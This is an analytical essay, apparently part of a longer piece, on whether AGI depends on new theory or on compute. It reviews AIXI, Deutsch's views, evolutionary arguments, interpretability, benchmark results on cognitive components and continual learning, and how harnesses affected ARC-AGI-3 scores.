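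Another problem is that AIXI isn't part of the world it reasons about. It considers only computable explanations but is itself incomputable, so those explanations can't include AIXI or another agent like it. A real AI runs on chips that can overheat and shares the world with other AIs. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory that addresses this by letting universal agents reason about environments that contain one another.

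Legg and Hutter both worked on the 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, which says that their theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. The report compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately give engineers a design for a modern combustion engine. It also says that people may build superintelligence before anyone unites the theory with the practice of deep learning.

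The theory somewhat supports prediction training, but a developer can't use it to choose which network to train or to determine whether next year's model will be able to run a business.

### Deutsch's missing philosophy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that intelligence must be understood before it can be built, and that philosophers rather than engineers will have to supply that understanding. He argued this in a 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to emulate any physical object, including a brain.

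Deutsch thinks the ability to create new explanations sets people apart. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing, criticising their guesses and discarding the bad ones, not by extracting theories from observations. Deutsch thinks AI researchers have this backwards when they try to build a machine that turns experiences and rewards into ideas. He compares their approach to treating infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours. In the full version, published in *Aeon Magazine*, he says that hoping to build AGI without understanding it is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are tall enough. Moravec also used flight as an analogy, but he thought that enough power would make anything fly.

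In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) went on to argue that to build an AGI, developers will have to stop training programs to meet testable objectives. A chess program has a fixed goal, and programmers improve it by steering its search towards moves that serve that goal. An AGI could decide to play for an amusing position, invent a different game or refuse to play, so nobody can specify in advance what counts as the right output.

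A system's abilities can go far beyond the objective that produced it. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, yet it produced people who write symphonies and decide not to have children. A fixed training objective could likewise produce a system that sets its own goals.

In a 2012 reply to Deutsch, Goertzel blamed the lack of progress on weak hardware, scarce funding and the difficulty of getting different components to work together. If he is right, sixty years of failure are poor evidence that researchers had the wrong philosophy. A program limited to about 1 MIPS, as most AI programs were until 1990, would have failed even with a design based on Popper's philosophy. But Goertzel's reply doesn't show that the researchers' ideas were good enough.

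Later events favour Goertzel. Deutsch wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever", in the same year AlexNet set off the boom in neural networks. Developers have made enormous progress since, using the kind of training he rejects and without the philosophical advance he thought they needed.

Deutsch can answer that none of the resulting systems is an AGI, but he has accepted a test that could prove him wrong. In September 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. If developers built such a system with today's kind of training, the philosophical advance would have been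 unnecessary.

AI has made progress on the part of the test that involves solving hard problems. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. They also cite an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups. But people had already identified both problems as important, so the proofs are weaker evidence that a model can find important problems itself.

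Even Deutsch thinks the missing knowledge may be small, plausibly a single idea. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the relevant information must be in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. Voss also started from the similarity between people and apes, but he concluded that most of the work is in reaching ape-level intelligence.

### What evolution shows

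Evolution produced human minds through a process that involved no understanding. People should therefore be able to build minds too, perhaps without a theory of how they work.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two versions of the argument that engineers can build intelligence because evolution produced it. In the first, engineers imitate evolution by breeding programs on fast computers. This would take little understanding of intelligence but an impractical amount of compute, unless they found enormous shortcuts. In the second, evolution's success shows that workable designs for intelligence are not too hard to find, so engineers will probably find one by some method. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this version also requires confidence in engineers, which needs evidence other than evolution's success.

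Both versions assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who asks how likely it was to evolve would be living on one of those planets. The fact that humans exist therefore may not show whether intelligence is easy or almost impossible to evolve.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

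- The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random pick from everyone who exists. Heads guaranteed you a low room number, while tails gave you only a 1 in 100 chance of one. The odds are therefore 100 to 1 in favour of heads.
- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for the outcome with more people. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

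The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains far more observers like us. Many people will find it hard to accept that the assumption also requires anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that they live in one.

With self-sampling alone, human existence leaves the question open, but other clever animals provide evidence. Observers will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find it on distant branches of the family tree. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Crows did too, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a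 hook to fetch food without any training. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore probably doesn't take extraordinary luck, but luck may have played a part in the origin of nervous systems or in the final step to human intelligence.

The timing of evolution also suggests that human intelligence didn't depend on hundreds of hard steps, meaning steps that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose Earth has about 5.6 billion years in which life could evolve, and intelligence appeared after 4.5 billion. Among planets that complete n hard steps in time, the share that finish at least as early as Earth did is roughly (4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ. This share is just over a fifth for seven steps, but about one in 3 billion for a hundred. There could still have been a handful of hard steps, each of them extremely unlikely.

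Scientists still dispute whether there were any hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose a model without them. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends the older view, partly because it would explain why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution, but not severely.

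Experiments with neural networks avoid this problem, because researchers would still have been around to see the failure if training a network to predict text had produced only gibberish. The success of this training is therefore better evidence than human evolution that a simple process can produce sophisticated abilities without a designer who understands them, though it doesn't show that the same process will produce AGI.

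### What developers can predict and explain

Scaling laws let developers forecast a model's average prediction error. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that these laws hold even for models with 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one GPU. Other researchers had missed this because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the size of each training step. Lourie and colleagues saw no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. They found this better experimental method by running a large number of experiments.

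Individual abilities are much harder to forecast. Lourie and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that performance scales reliably on as few as 39% of tasks. Some abilities appear suddenly, and others get worse before they get better. Lourie and colleagues also cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same average error have the same abilities, even if their designs differ. A developer may therefore know that two future models will have the same abilities without knowing what those abilities will be.

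Researchers can also look inside a trained model. In mechanistic interpretability, they try to identify circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a particular computation. They can test whether a component matters by changing its activity and seeing whether the model's output changes. They can now find circuits largely automatically, but working out what each part does still takes much human labour.

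*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do that work. An agent observes a component, proposes what it does, tests the idea by intervening and revises its explanation. In tests on 84 partly artificial circuits with 163 labelled components, the agents produced useful explanations. The method also worked on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model.

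That is progress, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a tiny model, and explaining reasoning or planning in frontier systems.

Developers who understand only fragments of how their systems work have built ones that can prove famous theorems. This is strong evidence that a training method can produce very capable systems without a theory of why it works. The lack of a theory is still a problem when a model can't do something. If nobody knows what mechanism the ability requires, nobody can predict whether a larger model will acquire it, and the only way to find out is to pay to train one.

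## Which components of intelligence current systems have

Researchers can't determine a model's abilities by inspecting its parameters, so they usually divide intelligence into components and test each one separately. The results are evidence about whether progress depends more on computing power or on missing knowledge. An ability that improves with every new model probably doesn't require a new discovery, but one that stays at zero from one generation to the next might require one.

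### Two ways to divide up a mind

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists built it by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which scores rise and fall together. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
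| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; don't invent facts | 4% | 4% |
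| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point improvement over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Most of the rest came from mathematics and reasoning. Scores for memory storage and memory retrieval did not change.

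These scores are now out of date, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so evidence about later models has to come from other tests.

Google DeepMind's framework (Burnell and colleagues, March 2026) divides the mind differently, into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the others. Knowledge is part of memory. Speed is not a separate faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

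They propose a protocol with three stages:

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent party should check the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what share of those people the system beats.

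The result is a profile of separate scores, which are not averaged into a total. A system might outperform 99% of people at reasoning but only 20% at social cognition.

When the framework came out, few good tests existed for half of its components. Burnell and Kelly named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the largest gaps, and Google offered $200,000 in prizes to outsiders who could help fill them. The best evidence from 2026 therefore covers some components much better than others.

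### Knowledge, mathematics and reasoning

Knowledge and language come from prediction training, and GPT-5 lost only one of the 20 points available for them. Its larger problem was failing to detect gaps in its knowledge. Khoja and Hiscott report that it made up answers more than 30% of the time on a set of obscure factual questions.

Testers have since started testing knowledge that hardly anybody has. Humanity's Last Exam includes questions about ancient Palmyrene script and the tendons of hummingbirds. The University of Sydney published *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* in January 2026, but by November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. A model with tools can look things up, so this score reflects research skill as well as stored knowledge.

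Developers improve models' mathematics and reasoning mainly by training them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and by letting them reason at length before answering. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, and testing the best systems on school algebra is of little use after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

GPT-5 lost three points in reasoning. It lost two for finding patterns, a weakness that Khoja and Hiscott attribute to difficulty with pictures. It lost the third by scoring zero on adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate with a card-sorting test where the player has to infer the rule from hearing only "right" or "wrong" after each card. That score is probably out of date, since GPT-6 Astra beats people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, whose games also come without instructions.

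### Perception

Developers typically enable a model to process images by cutting each picture into small patches, converting each patch into a list of numbers and feeding these to the network along with the text. This works well for recognising objects and describing scenes. Khoja and Hiscott compare older models to a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to recognise a dog but too short to count the people in a crowd.

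Models are improving at some harder visual tasks. On part of a spatial reasoning test from Apple, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025. People scored 88.9%. Models still do poorly on other tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a test of 85 questions that require a viewer to scan a whole picture or trace a path through it, for example to count its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

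That was in July, before Astra, but newer models haven't closed the gap. *HumanSightBench* (2026), released in November, contains 2,876 questions that people find easy, from reading text in images to tracking objects. It excludes ambiguous questions, so a wrong answer more likely reflects poor visual perception than a misunderstanding, and models still showed consistent weaknesses.

The most careful study of such failures is also from November. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably 18 models handle elementary tasks. They identified 23 simple abilities from social media posts that showed new models making silly mistakes, then wrote new questions. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable by ordinary people, and embarrassing for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four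 tries. One question shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family contains an original and three close variants. The five best models scored as follows:

- Correct on a single try: 96% to 98%
- Families answered consistently, across all the variants and repeated tries: 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%

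The top score for consistency belonged to GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

The best models' errors appear to cluster on particular questions rather than occur at random. Suppose that passing a family takes 16 correct answers, four for each variant, and that a model gets each one right 97% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The best models pass far more.

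Many of those questions involve pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Developers therefore can't fix poor visual perception just by using more inference compute, though better training might fix it, as it did on Apple's test. The 73% figure depends on the choice of questions, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately picked ones that models had failed.

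Hearing has had less attention. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech, but none for telling apart the sounds within words, keeping a beat or judging a tune.

### Working memory

A model's context serves as its working memory. For each new token, the network processes all the text and other data in the context and gives more weight to the relevant parts. The context can hold whole books, far more than the handful of items people can keep in mind.

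This advantage applies mostly to text. In working memory, GPT-5 got both points for text but only two of the other eight, which cover sounds, pictures and combinations of them. On a test of tracking where things are in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, so this ability is also improving, but GPT-5 was still below the human average.

### Why networks forget

Both models scored zero in only one domain, long-term memory storage, which is closely tied to continual learning. A person who starts a new job can learn its routines within weeks without forgetting how to ride a bicycle. But when developers train a finished language model further on new material, it tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

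A network with two weights is enough to show why. Suppose its output is w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, and both weights start at 1.

- Old fact: the input (1, 1) should give 2, and it does.
- New fact: the input (1, 0) should give 3, but it gives 1.
- Training on the new fact raises w₁ to 3. It leaves w₂ alone, because w₂ has no effect on this error.
- The old fact now gives 3 + 1 = 4, which is wrong.

Weights of 3 and −1 would get both facts right, but the training program never finds them because the new data doesn't include the old fact. A language model has billions of weights instead of two, but most of them also serve many purposes.

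If the developer mixes old examples with the new one, the program finds the right weights. This remedy is called replay, or rehearsal. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) dates the discovery of the problem to 1989 and most of the modern remedies to 2016 and 2017. Developers can also penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, train the new version of a network to imitate the old one, or add new weights for each new task.

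Replay is the simplest of these, but people who adapt a released model often don't have the original data. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) offers a partial workaround. In experiments on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, forgetting was concentrated in the output weights of tokens that rarely appear in the new text. At each prediction, training raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others, so the score of a token that never appears in the new text only goes down. Each adjustment starts out tiny, but the standard training algorithm rescales every weight's adjustments to a similar size, so small, consistent adjustments become full-sized steps.

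Changing one line of that algorithm removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting, in models of up to 12 billion parameters, without harming the new learning. Adding replay raised the reduction to 80% in a test on Korean text. The fix works only where the new material leaves out much of the vocabulary, as when a model learns a new language, so it wouldn't solve the two-weight example. In those cases, though, a detail of the optimiser caused much of the forgetting, a problem known since 1989.

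Models may retain some of the knowledge they seem to have forgotten. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching models twenty facts, one after another. Sometimes a model stopped using an early fact in its answers but still gave that fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. In such cases, the problem is at least partly recall.

### Notes, retrieval and long context

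Companies mostly avoid the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged and storing experience elsewhere. An agent can keep its whole history in its context, write notes to itself, or save memories in a database and retrieve the relevant ones. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories that agents store as ordinary files, which developers can inspect and export. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic added a feature called dreaming, in which an agent reviews its recent work and picks out what is worth remembering.

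*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents learn this way. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. An agent that remembers what the names mean should soon need very few. Halfway through, the tables change, and the agent has to drop some of what it has learned.

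A clever agent might score well without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran every agent twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on each question, and calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. Among four methods tested with GPT-5.4, the more elaborate kinds of memory added little.

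| What the agent keeps | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| A database, from which it retrieves the ten most relevant memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| A playbook, updated after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad it edits itself | 7.8% | $14.30 |

The margins of error reach nine points, but the playbook clearly wasn't worth its price. Agents often drew a false lesson early and stuck to it even when feedback contradicted it. Better models may make fewer such mistakes. Snorkel AI, where several of the benchmark's designers work, reports that Claude Fable has since outperformed Sonnet and Opus.

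Keeping everything in context works over tens of problems, but a career involves far more. If an agent read and wrote a million tokens a day (an illustrative figure), it would accumulate 250 million in a working year and have to find the relevant ones each time it acted. More memory chips would help, so for a while companies can use more hardware instead of continual learning. Khoja and Hiscott consider long contexts impractical for work that lasts weeks or months.

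*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt at each level.

The locked levels make those figures look like stronger evidence of poor learning than they are. An agent that passed a steady 76% of the levels it reached would clear about 47% of all the levels and finish about 25% of the tasks. The score alone is therefore weak evidence about learning. Later levels may also be harder, in which case a steady pass rate would mean that the agent was learning.

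### Learning in the weights

Some researchers think outside notes will never be enough and a model has to change its parameters. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model studied three unrelated subjects in turn: tool use, financial question answering, and biology.

A model can forget what it has learned even when its weights don't change. One such method rewrites the model's instructions after each round of practice. It raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology, because the new instructions had replaced the old ones. Self-distillation trains the model on new material while also pulling it towards its own earlier answers. It was the most stable method, and the only one that left the model at least as good as it had started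 in all three subjects.

The researchers also tested the model on facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, where it should replace what is outdated and leave the rest alone. Self-distillation's stability made it bad at this, since it keeps old answers whether or not they are still true. Reinforcement learning updated facts best, but unreliable rewards easily disrupted it. A system that learned as people do would need to distinguish what to keep from what to replace, and none of the eight methods can do that in general.

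*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model improved itself without further training. The model, which has 27 billion parameters, was given its own weights, its graded answers and the ability to run itself. It worked out why it was failing and edited the weights responsible, which raised its accuracy on new problems by 6.6 points. In one family of models, only the largest improved, while the smaller ones made no edit or damaged themselves.

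This suggests that scale could help with continual learning, as the hardware view would predict. But *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a way to train models on their experience with users, cites a finding that larger models forget more during further training. Continual learning would also require thousands of edits that don't undo one another, which is much harder than making one edit that helps.

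Even a perfect method for updating released models might not reach users quickly. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of certification, not the computing time. Benchmark results, safety reviews and customers' tests apply only to the exact weights tested, so any change makes them out of date. Business decisions may therefore be part of the reason today's products don't retain new information.

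Work from 2026 fits Khoja and Hiscott's guess that continual learning needs a breakthrough close to existing ideas. Researchers now have several partial solutions, mostly built from replay, distillation and reinforcement learning, and each fails in different cases. Hendrycks and colleagues' score of zero still holds for a model on its own, but it is out of date for a whole product, which can recall yesterday's conversation from its notes.

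### Planning and social understanding

Models plan by writing out their reasoning, and the harness lets them revise a plan as they carry it out. Developers also divide work among several models. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a lead agent that investigates a software failure by sending other agents to search the error logs, support tickets and recent changes, then combines their findings. This is a much harder planning problem than the one in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, a two-week trip to three cities with limited flights, which GPT-5 had already solved.

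There is much less evidence on social understanding. GPT-4 scored zero on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, and GPT-5 got full marks. In a typical question, Mary picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps in a shop, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know that they are mouldy.

Burnell and colleagues define social cognition more broadly, to include responding appropriately in social situations. A model could answer every question about Mary correctly and still misjudge a tense meeting. Learning to predict stories and conversations probably gives models much of this ability, but without better tests nobody can say how they compare with people.

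### Physical action

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement, while Burnell and colleagues count control of a body or a robot as part of generation. Roboticists increasingly train robots the same way developers train language models. People steer a robot through a task many times, and a network learns to predict the next movement from the camera images and an instruction. The robot may then practise in simulation. But recordings of hand movements are scarce, and robots still need training for each new job, as LeCun complained.

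Part of the difficulty arises before an agent moves. *TriPhysBench* (2026) contains physics problems in which an agent must first gather the information it needs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, scored 0.71 on the easy problems and 0.40 on the hard ones, which require more gathering. It and two much smaller models failed to identify the right physical relationship in 6% to 34% of cases and the right quantities in 56% to 92%. Their main difficulty was connecting the physics to the scene in front of them, which looks like the same weakness in perception that shows up on still pictures.

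### Whether human categories suit machines

Human abilities are correlated, so psychologists can test a person on a few dozen tasks and draw conclusions about thousands of other tasks. Anyone who can prove a theorem can also read the colours on a neon sign. Models don't follow this pattern, so a high score on a human test is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. The University of Sydney's article goes further and calls it "fundamentally misleading" to use human ability tests as benchmarks for AI.

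Burnell and colleagues share some of these doubts. They expect that parts of human cognition won't matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities with no human counterpart. For example, models already take in text directly as tokens, while people have to see, hear or touch it. But a list of what people do is a reasonable place to start if the question is whether a machine can do the same. Burnell and colleagues' approach also avoids assuming that the machine works like a brain, because it measures what a system achieves, however it does it.

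The weights are harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally to reward breadth, but they divide the points within each domain strangely. Planning is worth 1% of the total, while keeping a beat and judging music are worth 2% together. A system that lacked only the ability to plan would therefore score 99%, one point higher than a system that lacked only those two musical abilities.

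Weighting all domains equally also hides how uneven a system's abilities are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses a range of averaging rules, most of which lower the score more for weak domains, and gives GPT-5 about 24% instead of 57%. Neither total shows which gap matters most. Six more points for vision would raise the simple average as much as six more for long-term memory, but only the memory improvement would let an assistant learn its job.

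## How far the components work together as one general system

A list of separate scores can't show whether a system can use its abilities together. Someone starting an unfamiliar job has to look around, guess how things work, remember what happened, choose a goal and plan how to reach it, and a weakness in any of these can ruin the rest. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests all of these abilities at once. The best model scored 0.5% at launch. Six months later another model scored 99.9%, and people have argued since about how much of that result is due to the model and how much to its harness, the software around it.

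### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players aren't told what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so broad knowledge helps little. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic idea. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Nothing happens between moves, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

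The score depends on how many moves a player needs:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If the human baseline is 20 moves, an agent that takes 40 scores 25% and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and an agent can earn a little extra on a level by beating the baseline, though no game can score above 100%. Only moves in the game count, so the agent can reason for as long as it likes without losing points. The test therefore measures how little experience a system needs, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires, but not how much compute it uses.

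Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level is roughly the median result among the people who completed it. Because this leaves out people who got stuck, scoring 100% is harder than matching a typical participant.

The 135 games come in three sets, and scores from different sets aren't comparable:

- The 25 public games are easier, and anyone can play them.
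- The 55 semi-private games are hidden. The foundation uses them to test commercial models, which run on the companies' own servers, so there is a small risk of leaks.
- The 55 fully private games are for the prize contest.

The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use many rules that the public games don't. The foundation does not count public scores as official. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

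### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The models of spring 2026 had most of the necessary abilities but failed to connect them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises the errors. The models sometimes noticed what one action did without working out the general rule, mistook a new game for a familiar one, or finished an early level without learning anything that helped later.

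In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous" for a model so good at other things. The score also puzzled OpenAI, which pointed out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

OpenAI found part of the explanation in the official harness, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also began dropping the oldest moves when the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which condenses a long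 history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens.

That is the tripling in OpenAI's title, and it happened on the easier games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues list Sol's public score as 13.33% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Measured from 7.8%, the improvement would look nearly fivefold.

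In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO, using Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on the public games. NVIDIA had built AVO for difficult engineering work, such as speeding up GPU kernels, and then connected it to the games. AVO's main agent plans, acts, checks the results and saves what it learns, while a supervisor program intervenes if progress stalls. NVIDIA compares the 100% with about 30% for the model alone. The difference measures AVO's contribution only if both scores come from the same games, and a score on public games doesn't show how well AVO would do on hidden ones.

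GPT-6 Astra allowed a cleaner comparison in September, because the foundation tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done for Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

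Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, complained that much of the launch coverage had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the effects of a newer model and a better harness. Switching from Sol to Astra on the standard harness raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, and then giving Astra the better harness raised it to 99.9%.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the foundation's December results showed the same pattern at two companies. The foundation's official scores for commercial models come from the semi-private games.

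| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

Entries in the separate prize contest must run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

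### Did the harness fit the test?

The foundation had reason to distrust harnesses. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The designers had apparently put their own understanding of some games into the software, the same problem Voss described in his call-centre business.

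A better harness can make the model do the understanding. In *Schema* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one that has the model learn a game roughly as a scientist would:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each move will do.
2. The harness replays every past move through the program and reports each wrong prediction, so the model can correct it.
3. The model searches inside the program for a series of moves that should reach a goal. This costs no real moves.
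4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public games with an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. Zeng and colleagues tested which steps mattered by removing them one at a time and running Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The full system scored 72.9%, compared with 58.8% when written notes replaced the program and 52.4% without the check during play. In one game, the agent without this check assumed it could use a refuelling station twice. It followed its plan for 42 moves after the first sign of trouble, returned to the empty station and ran out of energy.

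Schema could still suit ARC-AGI-3 unusually well, since these games have exact rules that a short program can capture. It also helped on two other tests of unfamiliar environments, though both are games too. On DiG-bench, where an agent discovers hidden rules in strings of symbols, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort solved 19 of 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, it solved all 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness.

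Rodionov's experiment suggests that elaborate harnesses matter less as models improve. He works at SingularityNET, which Goertzel helped found, and had previously built an agent that relied on tested programs much as Schema does. He compared four versions, all able to run code, to see whether the agent needed those programs. The simplest version only had to keep a written description of the game's rules. With two models at two levels of reasoning effort, the average score rose from 34% at the weakest setting to 73% at the strongest, while the best and worst versions at any one setting differed by only 5 to 14 points.

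Sol's scores on the public games show how much the harness can hide.

| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and compaction on | 38.3% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 62.3% |
| Codex with a written description of the rules (Rodionov) | 96.0% |
| Schema | 96.7% |
| Codex with a program tested against past moves (Rodionov) | 98.8% |

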